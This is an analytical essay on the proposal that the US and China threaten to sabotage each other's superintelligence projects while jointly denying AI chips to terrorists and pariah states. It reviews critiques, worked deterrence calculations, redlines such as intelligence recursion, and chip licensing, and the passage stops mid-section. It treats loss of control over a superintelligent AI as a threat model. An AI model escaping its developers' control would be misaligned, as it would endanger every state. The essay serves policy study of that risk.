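# Combining mutual AI deterrence between great powers with joint denial of AI chips to rogue actors

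## What do the proposals combine, and why?

Much recent writing on advanced AI and national security borrows two ideas from the nuclear age, deterrence and nonproliferation. Deterrence means stopping a rival from doing something by threatening to punish it or make it fail. Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous technology, or the materials for it, away from those who do not yet have it. The United States and the Soviet Union did both during the Cold War, aiming missiles at each other while working to keep other countries from building the bomb. In March 2025 three American authors proposed a similar arrangement on AI for the United States and China. Each would threaten to sabotage any project that might give the other dominance through AI, and both would keep advanced AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

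*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), sets out the proposal. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They wrote one version for general readers and a longer one for experts, which they posted on 7 March 2025 and revised on 14 April. Hendrycks explained the timing in a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He said that AI was improving quickly at software engineering and other work that takes long reasoning, and that China had nearly caught up, so a plan that relied on the United States racing ahead no longer looked safe.

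The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists the strategy's three parts as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. To be competitive, a state strengthens itself by adopting AI in its armed forces, making chips at home, writing rules for AI agents and softening the effects of automation. It can do all of that without its rival's help. Deterrence and nonproliferation are difficult to combine because they require the same two governments to threaten each other and to pursue a common aim.

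### Terms from the nuclear age

The authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, a looser term that often means AI able to do the intellectual work of a typical person. The authors fear that superintelligence could give one state a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over its rivals.

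In the interview, Hendrycks described how a company with about 200 researchers could build an AI that does AI research well, then run 100,000 copies of it at a hundred times human speed, making progress explosive. If the state behind the project keeps control of the resulting AI, it could use it against other states, perhaps by designing a missile defence good enough to neutralise their nuclear forces. If it loses control, every state is in danger. Rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

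In the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side keeps enough weapons safe from surprise attack, for example on submarines, to devastate an attacker even after being hit first. Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the United States and China don't launch nuclear attacks on each other because the country attacked would very probably retaliate with devastating effect.

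Hendrycks and his co-authors modelled the name of their deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, rivals meet any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less closely than its name suggests, because rivals threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

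Nuclear nonproliferation works by controlling materials. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricts its members' exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Bomb makers need uranium enriched in its rare fissile isotope, and governments can watch for the large, costly plants that enrich it. AI has a similar bottleneck in compute, the processing power used to train and run it, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Hendrycks and Schmidt, in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, urged Washington to treat those chips "more like uranium" and keep tight records of where they go.

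Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives figures that make chips look easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip are done by a single company. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so controls could exempt ordinary electronics. Unlike enriched uranium, which stays usable, chips go out of date within a few years, so a buyer who loses access soon falls behind.

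The comparison has weak points. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring ever more compute, and he grants that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would undercut his scheme. A trained model is also a file, so someone who steals its weights, the numbers that training produces, can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run the model. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore add two measures to compute security, their term for knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from unauthorised users. They want developers to guard model weights like other sensitive information, and to build in safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests.

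### Intent and capability

Hendrycks and colleagues match each danger with its own response:

| Threat | Response | Part of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A state builds superintelligence, keeps control of it and dominates its rivals | Rivals threaten to sabotage the project | Deterrence |
| A state loses control of the AI it is building | Rivals threaten to sabotage the project | Deterrence |
| Terrorists or other rogue actors use AI to make bioweapons or mount cyberattacks | States track chips; developers guard model weights and add safeguards | Nonproliferation |
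| An invasion of Taiwan cuts off the supply of AI chips | States build chip factories at home | Competitiveness |
| Rapid automation unsettles politics | Governments cushion the disruption | Competitiveness |

Sabotage threats and chip controls appear in different rows because harm requires both intent and capability, and the proposals are based on the view that each kind of actor can be pressured on only one of them. China trains its own advanced models, and nobody can take that ability away without intolerable consequences. But it has cities, industry and a government that wants to survive, so threats can constrain its intent.

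Terrorists may have nothing that a government can threaten. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that suicide attackers are hard to punish by retaliating, so a regime like mutual assured destruction (MAD) does not apply to them. If threats won't deter such people, governments have to limit their capabilities.

The reasoning is weaker for some of the actors it is meant to cover. In the interview, Hendrycks used "rogue actors" as shorthand for terrorists and others who are imprudent, irrational or careless about their own survival. In the paper, the term also covers small pariah states. Yet North Korea's rulers care a great deal about survival, and other states have deterred them from major war for decades. The case for denying chips to such a government needs a different basis, perhaps the risk that it would sell what it built or misjudge a crisis.

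Hendrycks's argument that rivals would cooperate on denial depends on the capability involved. Expert-level skill in virology adds little to a superpower that already has nuclear weapons, but in the wrong hands it could threaten that superpower's survival. He compares this to the Biological Weapons Convention, in which states renounced what he called "poor man's atom bombs". AI that could find submarines in the ocean, however, would endanger the forces that make nuclear retaliation certain, and he expects a rival to sabotage it. Washington and Beijing could therefore share an interest in suppressing the first capability while standing ready to attack each other over the second.

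Kevin Frazier, who conducted the interview, pressed Hendrycks on this, asking whether China might let militants in the Middle East have advanced AI in order to draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks thought this unlikely for biological weapons, since a pathogen can evolve and China would itself be vulnerable. He also said AI capabilities are so entangled that a state would struggle to hand over some without others, though he allowed that the incentives could depend on the capability. His answer is convincing for pathogens but weaker for hacking tools, because an attacker can aim them at one country's networks, and states have often armed proxies with weapons that can be aimed.

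### Three strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and his co-authors present their plan as an alternative to three others. One would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or the release of models. They do not consider this a credible security policy. Its supporters hold that AI helps defenders more than attackers, but Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure favour the attacker. Barnett and Scher think some biological weapons will be much easier to make than to defend against.

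Under a voluntary moratorium, states or companies would stop development, either at once or when tests reveal a hazardous capability. The objection is that armed forces want those capabilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja later repeated the point, arguing that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

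This is a good argument against a pause that relies on trust, but a weaker one against a verified pause, which Barnett and Scher favour. Their employer, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cap the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. Its drafters believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

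The monopoly strategy is a government crash programme to build superintelligence first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb. Fortune (2025) centred its report on the paper's rejection of this strategy. The paper argues that such a project assumes rivals will acquiesce, when they would instead detect the project and attack it. Hendrycks told Fortune that satellites would spot an enormous data centre in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished. The United States could not easily keep the work secret either. By his account, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at American AI companies, and the country would lose much of its advantage by excluding them.

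Barnett and Scher's own ratings weaken part of this objection. Comparing four possible futures, they rate the risk of war "high" both for an American national project and for a world of mutual sabotage threats. They rate the risks of losing control of AI and of a permanent authoritarian order "high" for the national project but "mid" for the sabotage world. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates the risk of conflict with or without their plan, and that agreed warnings and graduated responses would make that risk more manageable. Whether they would depends on how well the threats work.

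### Which other proposals pair the two halves

Few proposals combine mutual deterrence with joint chip denial. The TIME article by Hendrycks and Schmidt calls for threats against rival projects and stronger chip export controls, but it gives American federal agencies the job of shutting down illicit chip routes. It describes China as a rival and never as a partner in enforcement.

Barnett and Scher come closest to the full combination among writers outside the circle that proposed it. Their sabotage scenario includes possible nonproliferation agreements, such as coordinated export controls, security requirements and restrictions on openly released models. But they raise these as research questions, and they would prefer that an international halt replace the whole arrangement.

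Most of the debate after the paper concerned sabotage alone. Wildeford's critique is limited to it, as is MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which examines what would have to change for the threats to deter anyone. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reconstructs the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions, and also concerns whether states will forcibly stop each other. Even Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics in September 2025 added little about rogue actors.

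Other writers propose denial or cooperation without sabotage. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that meet international safety standards. He builds it on the existing American-led controls, which mainly target China, and expects China to stay outside at first. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, permits chip sales only to member states. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, campaigns for the Chip Security Act, an American bill that deals only with verifying where chips are.

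Daniel Castro's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), published by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, recommends that the two powers work together on technical safety through joint research, incident reporting and shared testing. It compares this to Soviet-American work on nuclear safety. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* says the United States and China have a special responsibility to prevent non-state actors from misusing AI. Neither paper addresses what would happen to that cooperation if each government were also preparing to disable the other's data centres.

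*Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, by Hass and Chan, reports that before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American Treasury officials named "security and threats from nonstate actors" as a subject on which he and President Xi might cooperate. Barnett and Scher observe that the plan would require AI companies to have security good enough to keep out terrorists, yet poor enough for a rival state to watch their work and sabotage it. The chip controls meant to stop rogue actors also already restrict China, whose help the plan needs. It is unclear whether two states can prepare to sabotage each other and still act together against third parties.

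## How is threatened sabotage supposed to restrain a rival power?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on the expectation that a government won't seek dominance through AI if it believes its rivals will sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors forecast that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and they advise governments to keep those projects exposed to attack and to manage the threats carefully. Wildeford, who wrote his critique with Oscar Delaney, complained that the paper did not separate the forecast from the advice. The distinction matters because states could attack each other's projects, as forecast, without gaining the stability that the advice is meant to bring.

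### The steps of the argument

The argument begins with the fear that a rival's superintelligence would threaten everyone else, whether or not the rival kept control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises would not remove this fear. In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

Such dominance requires a large lead, and Wildeford doubted that any country would get one because China was only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short lead could grow through intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. If research sped up enough, the country six months ahead could end up with far more capable AI than its rival. They quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead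 could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

Even a large lead in AI might not bring dominance. Delaney points out that states can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attack that disabled most of an arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also consider it deeply uncertain whether AI could give one country such dominance. But they observe that a government may act on its fear of a rival's dominance even if that fear is mistaken.

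Deterrence also depends on large AI projects being easy to damage. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most AI companies guard their information poorly, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The argument is that rivals will act because they have both motive and opportunity. Several critics doubted that governments would have the foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, as do military cyber units to prepare attacks on its data centres. This convincingly explains why states would prepare for sabotage, but less convincingly why a national leader would order it, especially against companies whose work most of the world regards as ordinary business. Delaney adds that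 influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could miss the danger until late.

The last step is that governments foresee all this and hold back. Without this step, there is sabotage but no deterrence. Most of the published criticism concerns whether it follows from the other steps.

### The escalation ladder

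An escalation ladder is a set of responses ordered from mildest to most severe. Under MAIM, it runs from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. A state would start with the mildest response and escalate only if its rival carried on.

David Abecassis's critique for MIRI describes several uses for such a ladder. It gives the target chances to back down before suffering much damage. The attacker can't know in advance how well milder measures will work, so it can try them first and see whether it needs stronger ones. Each step also demonstrates resolve, which words alone may not do. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

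Hendrycks and Khoja think the ladder would help even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions before they considered anything drastic.

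It would be hard to make the mildest acts of covert sabotage both deniable and clear as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require a victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. But they also say that early attacks can signal that a state has crossed a line. A victim may mistake an anonymous attack for a technical fault or blame the wrong country, and then it wouldn't learn whose line it had crossed.

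### Measures to keep the threats stable

Hendrycks and Khoja worry that governments will attack each other's AI projects suddenly and on poor information. They want rivals to discuss which activities would provoke a response and how the response would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want inspections and other verification, so that governments don't have to rely only on spies. Records of AI chips' locations could help by showing which sites have enough computing power to matter.

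Other measures would make an attack less destructive. Delaney writes that a government that preferred MAIM to a race would build data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, and stop short of the highest grade of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see into the project and, if necessary, disrupt it by cyberattack, without killing people or resorting to missiles. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

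All of this requires a government to leave some of its most valuable assets open to attack by an adversary. Wildeford outlines the opposite policy, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack, hardens its data centres and makes its progress hard to track. He calls that policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on redlines and escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that hardening is slow and expensive, so a country that tries it falls behind in the race it hoped to win. That may hold for a few years, but a government has no lasting reason to stay exposed once it can afford protection. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore treat MAIM as a temporary arrangement that should last until states can verify something more stable.

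### Preemption, denial and punishment

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation, MAIM relies on early interference. Strategists often reserve "preemption" for action against an imminent attack and use "prevention" for action against a more distant danger. The MAIM literature uses both words, but sabotaging a project that is months from completion is closer to prevention.

Because of this difference, Hendrycks and Khoja reject criticisms that judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Wildeford lists seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation nearly certain, including an unmistakable trigger, a visible launch, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike. He finds all seven missing or in doubt for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply shows that MAIM doesn't need some of these conditions. For example, a state that acts before a superintelligence exists doesn't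 need forces that could survive an attack by one.

A government needs a clear trigger and a reliable weapon at least as much to act early as to retaliate. When it acts early, it has to judge what a laboratory in another country is about to achieve, instead of responding to an attack it knows has happened.

MIRI distinguishes between two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a state that an action will fail, as when a country arms an ally against invasion. Deterrence by punishment persuades it that the action will leave it worse off even if it succeeds, as when a country threatens sanctions. Threatening to wreck an AI project is denial, while threatening the wider hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder is punishment. Abecassis notes that scholars often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial works only if the threatened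 state believes that failure is close to certain.

### A worked example

A made-up example shows how likely sabotage must be to work before the threat of it restrains a government. Suppose a project costs 10, is worth 100 to its owner if it succeeds, and will succeed unless a rival sabotages it. If sabotage works with probability *p*, the project returns 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. A government that cares only about averages will hold back when this return is less than the cost, which happens when *p* is above 90%.

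Now suppose successful sabotage adds a penalty of 40, perhaps from damage to other assets. The average result is then 100 × (1 − *p*) − 40*p* − 10, which falls below zero when *p* is above 90/140, or about 64%. The table shows results under different assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Prize of 100, no added penalty | More than 90% |
| Prize of 100, penalty of 40 | More than about 64% |
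| Prize of 1,000, no added penalty | More than 99% |
| Prize of 1,000, penalty of 40 | More than about 95% |
| Prize of 100, the 10 already spent, no added penalty | No chance short of certainty is enough |
| Prize of 100, the 10 already spent, penalty of 40 | More than about 71% |

The proposal describes the prize as complete dominance over all rivals, which makes deterrence harder because such a prize is worth more like 1,000 than 100. To bring the required chance back down to 64%, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to 540. MIRI also concludes, without using numbers, that deterring a government that sees the stakes as existential would probably require threatening broad punishment, with a much greater danger of war.

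The rows where the owner has already spent the 10 correspond to an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), they argued that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, since it loses the programme either way. A state facing that choice might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

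Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because the threats would still slow the project and push it towards safer methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but they concede much of the objection to deterrence, since they began by claiming that states would hold back.

Sabotage threats deter a government more easily if it fears losing control of its own AI, because it will value the prize less. If it saw a one-in-five chance of a disaster it valued at −200, the average value of an undisturbed project would drop from 100 to 40, and a 75% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it without any penalty. Governments are also often averse to risk, as MIRI acknowledges, and may abandon a gamble that looks worthwhile on average.

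If sabotage only delayed the project, reducing its value from 100 to 60, the owner would go ahead even if it was sure of being attacked. In a race, however, a delay long enough for the rival to catch up could remove the owner's whole advantage. MAIM might therefore work without destroying anything permanently, provided that the attacker could keep pace.

### Seeing a rival's progress

A threat to sabotage dangerous projects works only if states can recognise them. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four obstacles to this. Governments can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much and are much harder to see. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect it and respond. The work is spread over many companies and sites.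 Finally, the spying that MAIM requires is provocative, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory's progress can also steal its secrets.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek developed R1 for much less money than American companies were spending on their leading models, and credited this partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

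A government could attack over a false alarm or miss a real threat. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and respond too late. Each government knows that the other faces the same uncertainty, and Arnold fears a spiral in which a country attacks because it expects its rival to attack first. The two sides would also not see each other's work equally well. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, though Chinese companies reveal more by releasing open models.

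Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. It is fair not to blame MAIM for this, since governments would be suspicious of each other's AI projects even if nobody had written about it. But Arnold also objects that the threats will not work properly if states cannot see whom to threaten, and pointing out that other strategies have the same problem doesn't answer that. A false alarm also does more harm in a country that plans to respond with sabotage than in one with no plan to act on it.

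The proposed remedy is more transparency, but MIRI considers the plan for achieving it circular. Under the original proposal, states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Yet a state can't make a credible threat over an activity that it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could rely on espionage to support their threats at first, then supplement it with inspections. This solves the problem if spies can detect enough to make the threats credible, which is more plausible while laboratories remain easy to penetrate.

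### Intelligence recursion as a redline

A redline is an activity that a state says or implies will provoke a response. Hendrycks and his co-authors most often propose intelligence recursion as a redline. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and he expects it to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

MIRI objects that this is about as late as a redline could be. By the time a country has systems that can carry out recursion, it may be very close to a decisive advantage. A country could also approach the line gradually, giving AI slightly more of the research each month, so that a rival never has a clear moment to act. Strategists call this salami slicing. Moving the redline earlier is difficult because AI abilities tend to advance together, and a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI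 research too. Developers also often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training is over.

On timing, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between recursion and superintelligence. Delaney shows how much depends on that estimate. If progress is very fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, so MAIM is suited to speeds in between.

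Proponents argue that deterrence doesn't need exact redlines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Courts apply standards such as "reasonable" without defining them precisely. Delaney notes that Russian aircraft near NATO countries stay within certain limits, although nobody has published exactly what would get them shot down.

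These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but each concerns an unusual act that a government has to decide to commit. AI research goes on every day, and private companies do most of it, so a government could come close to the line without making any decision it recognised as dangerous. The argument therefore works better against critics who demand precise redlines than against the worry about salami slicing.

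AI development may already be approaching the line. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may be visible now, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering.

This is the kind of gradual approach that MIRI described, though it falls outside Hendrycks and Khoja's definition of recursion, which excludes research in which AI only assists people. MIRI expects the help that AI gives researchers to increase smoothly, so there may be no day on which a rival clearly ought to object. A government that wanted to act before full automation would have to decide how much acceleration to tolerate and find a way to measure it.

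A foreign government can test released models and see how quickly they improve, but it can't easily tell from those tests how much of a company's research is done by AI, or how capable its unreleased models are. Spies inside the company might find out more, though MIRI warns that a government would struggle to interpret their reports of the developers' own views.

MIRI would prefer redlines at an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which a rival could monitor far more easily. But countries would then have to give up much advanced AI development, including work with no military purpose, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want to avoid that.

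### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Even a government that saw the danger clearly might not be able to stop it. Wildeford notes that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and might learn to spread the work over many sites. Abecassis expects most attacks to cause delay. Developers can go back to saved earlier versions of a model. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, in which players act out a US–China AI race, the two sides regularly sabotaged each other and both slowed down, but neither stopped.

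Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are large, concentrated and badly protected, and that correcting this would take much time and effort. This is a strong argument that a major power could cause serious delay. But it does not show that sabotage would succeed more than nine times in ten, or even two times in three, and nobody has tested this on a leading AI project. The argument also becomes weaker if developers learn to train advanced models on less hardware or at scattered sites.

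A state's willingness to attack is a separate problem. The RAND critique warned that a state might attack too early because it had misread its rival's progress, and the critique called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja respond that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defence. If a country really were about to dominate the world, many people would agree with them. But the attacker decides whether that is so, on uncertain evidence, and the target will probably see the attack as unprovoked.

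The target can also make threats. Wildeford cites the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with such a threat, China's leaders could decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat as proof that vague warnings can deter. If it has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep China from attacking American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a government will take greater risks when it fears for its survival. That may be true, but it would make their example weaker evidence of how MAIM would work.

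Rendall and colleagues have doubts about whether fear of a rival's AI could lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has seen one. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and a strike on data centres would mean war with a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. An existing crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.

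MAIM seems to have a timing problem. Early in a rival's AI project, there is plenty of time to interfere, but the threat of sabotage is hard to believe because few leaders would risk a war over a project at that stage. Later, the threat is more believable, but there is less time to carry it out. The escalation ladder partly solves this because a government can start with mild measures that carry little risk of war, but those measures are also the least likely to stop a determined rival.

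Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group of RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Delaney estimates the probability of each main step, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, and the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. Still, they come from a co-author of one of the main critiques, and they imply that MAIM is unlikely but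 not negligible.

### When waiting offers no safety

The worked example assumed that a country loses nothing by holding back. Suppose instead that it expects to lose 50 because its rival will build superintelligence first. With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 40, going ahead is then the better choice on average unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Deterrence depends on what a government expects to happen if it waits as well as if it proceeds.

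Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines this with a formal model that he posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. It concerns the decision to deploy artificial general intelligence. Two rivals each choose when to deploy. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI does what its developer intended and yields a value *V*, of which the loser of the race receives a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. The two sides' average payoffs are:

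- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a government compares leading with following. The government will want to deploy once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

If *I* is 10, *π* is 50%, *D* is 100 and *S* is zero, again as an illustration, a government would rather lead than follow once *V* passes 20, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when *V* is above 120. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region," because a government there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If *D* rises to 1,000, the lower figure stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 1,020, so a worse danger widens the region.

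Tan contrasts this with the nuclear standoff, where a country that waits stays safe because its ability to strike back deters its rival. Waiting has a payoff of about zero, and the harm from a catastrophe counts only against attacking, so a larger *D* makes an attack less attractive. Tan argues that the AI race has no credible second strike. The winner would dominate the loser completely, and a catastrophe would hit both.

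The result depends on the strong assumptions that the two sides are identical, that they care only about average outcomes, and that the loser gets almost nothing. Most importantly, it assumes each side is sure the other will deploy if it holds back. Tan's model covers a race already under way. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found, in an earlier RAND model of the choice to enter the race, that mutual restraint could be stable when the harm from losing control is greater than the advantage of being first.

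Tan's model doesn't test MAIM directly because it gives neither side the option of sabotage. With that option added to the same numbers, a country that could always stop its rival from deploying could safely wait again, and the value at which it preferred to deploy would rise from 20 to 120. If it could stop its rival half the time, that value would be 70. Sabotage could therefore replace the missing second strike, but only to the extent that it is reliable, which is the weakness Wildeford and MIRI identified.

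Another of Tan's results bears on inspections. If each side can see that the other is far from success, both have time to be careful, but near the end the same openness may cause panic. A country that sees its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system of its own, or under MAIM it might choose a severe attack. Tan's remedy is to combine verification with a guaranteed share of the benefits for the loser. With an equal split, neither side gains anything by deploying first. The MAIM proposal relies mainly on threats and inspections, and includes less about what a country would receive for holding back.

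### Showing restraint

A government could also try to give its rivals less reason to attack. Patell and Guest propose that the United States credibly show its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust each other on this point, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a state could build such trust deliberately.

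An American promise of restraint faces two large obstacles to being credible. First, a promise made today might mean little once AI has freed the country from its usual constraints, since the gains from breaking it could outweigh any damage to its reputation. Second, leaders and their aims change, so a sincere promise from one administration may not bind the next. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

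Patell and Guest look for commitments that a country would suffer for breaking or could not break at all. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. Delaney raises a similar idea but doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to reassure other countries if they were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. In practice, those countries would be unsure whether such power was possible, whether the United States would get it and whether it would abuse it. This uncertainty is an advantage for restraint, because modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from going to war. But it weakens MAIM's threats, because a rival that isn't sure it faces destruction is less likely to risk a war.

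A US promise of restraint addresses the fear that the United States will use superintelligence against other countries, but does little about the fear that it will lose control of the superintelligence. A country worried about an AI disaster would want evidence that the project was safe, which a promise to respect its sovereignty would not provide.

Two of the RAND critics have since developed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. They want to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress, and draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Their approach conflicts with MAIM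 because they want AI systems and the industry around them to withstand disruption, while Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable so that rivals can stop them. A government would have to choose between these approaches when deciding where to build its data centres and how well to protect them.

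## How would AI chips be kept from rogue actors, and what would that prevent?

A terrorist group has no large data centre that a government could threaten to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose keeping advanced AI chips from such groups, and from small pariah states, through controls that would follow each chip from its first sale to its destruction. These controls would make it much harder to collect thousands of chips in secret, but would do far less to stop someone who needs only a few, which is enough for many of the dangerous uses of AI.

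### Licences, resales and inspections

A company selling high-end AI chips would first apply for a licence, listing the chips, the buyer and any transfers the buyer planned. In the United States, the application would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that already licenses sensitive exports. Officials could refuse buyers they knew to be dangerous, and the applications would give them an inventory to compare with later evidence. A front company would defeat this step, because the inventory would list a respectable firm in a permitted country and nothing in the paperwork would show who was behind it.

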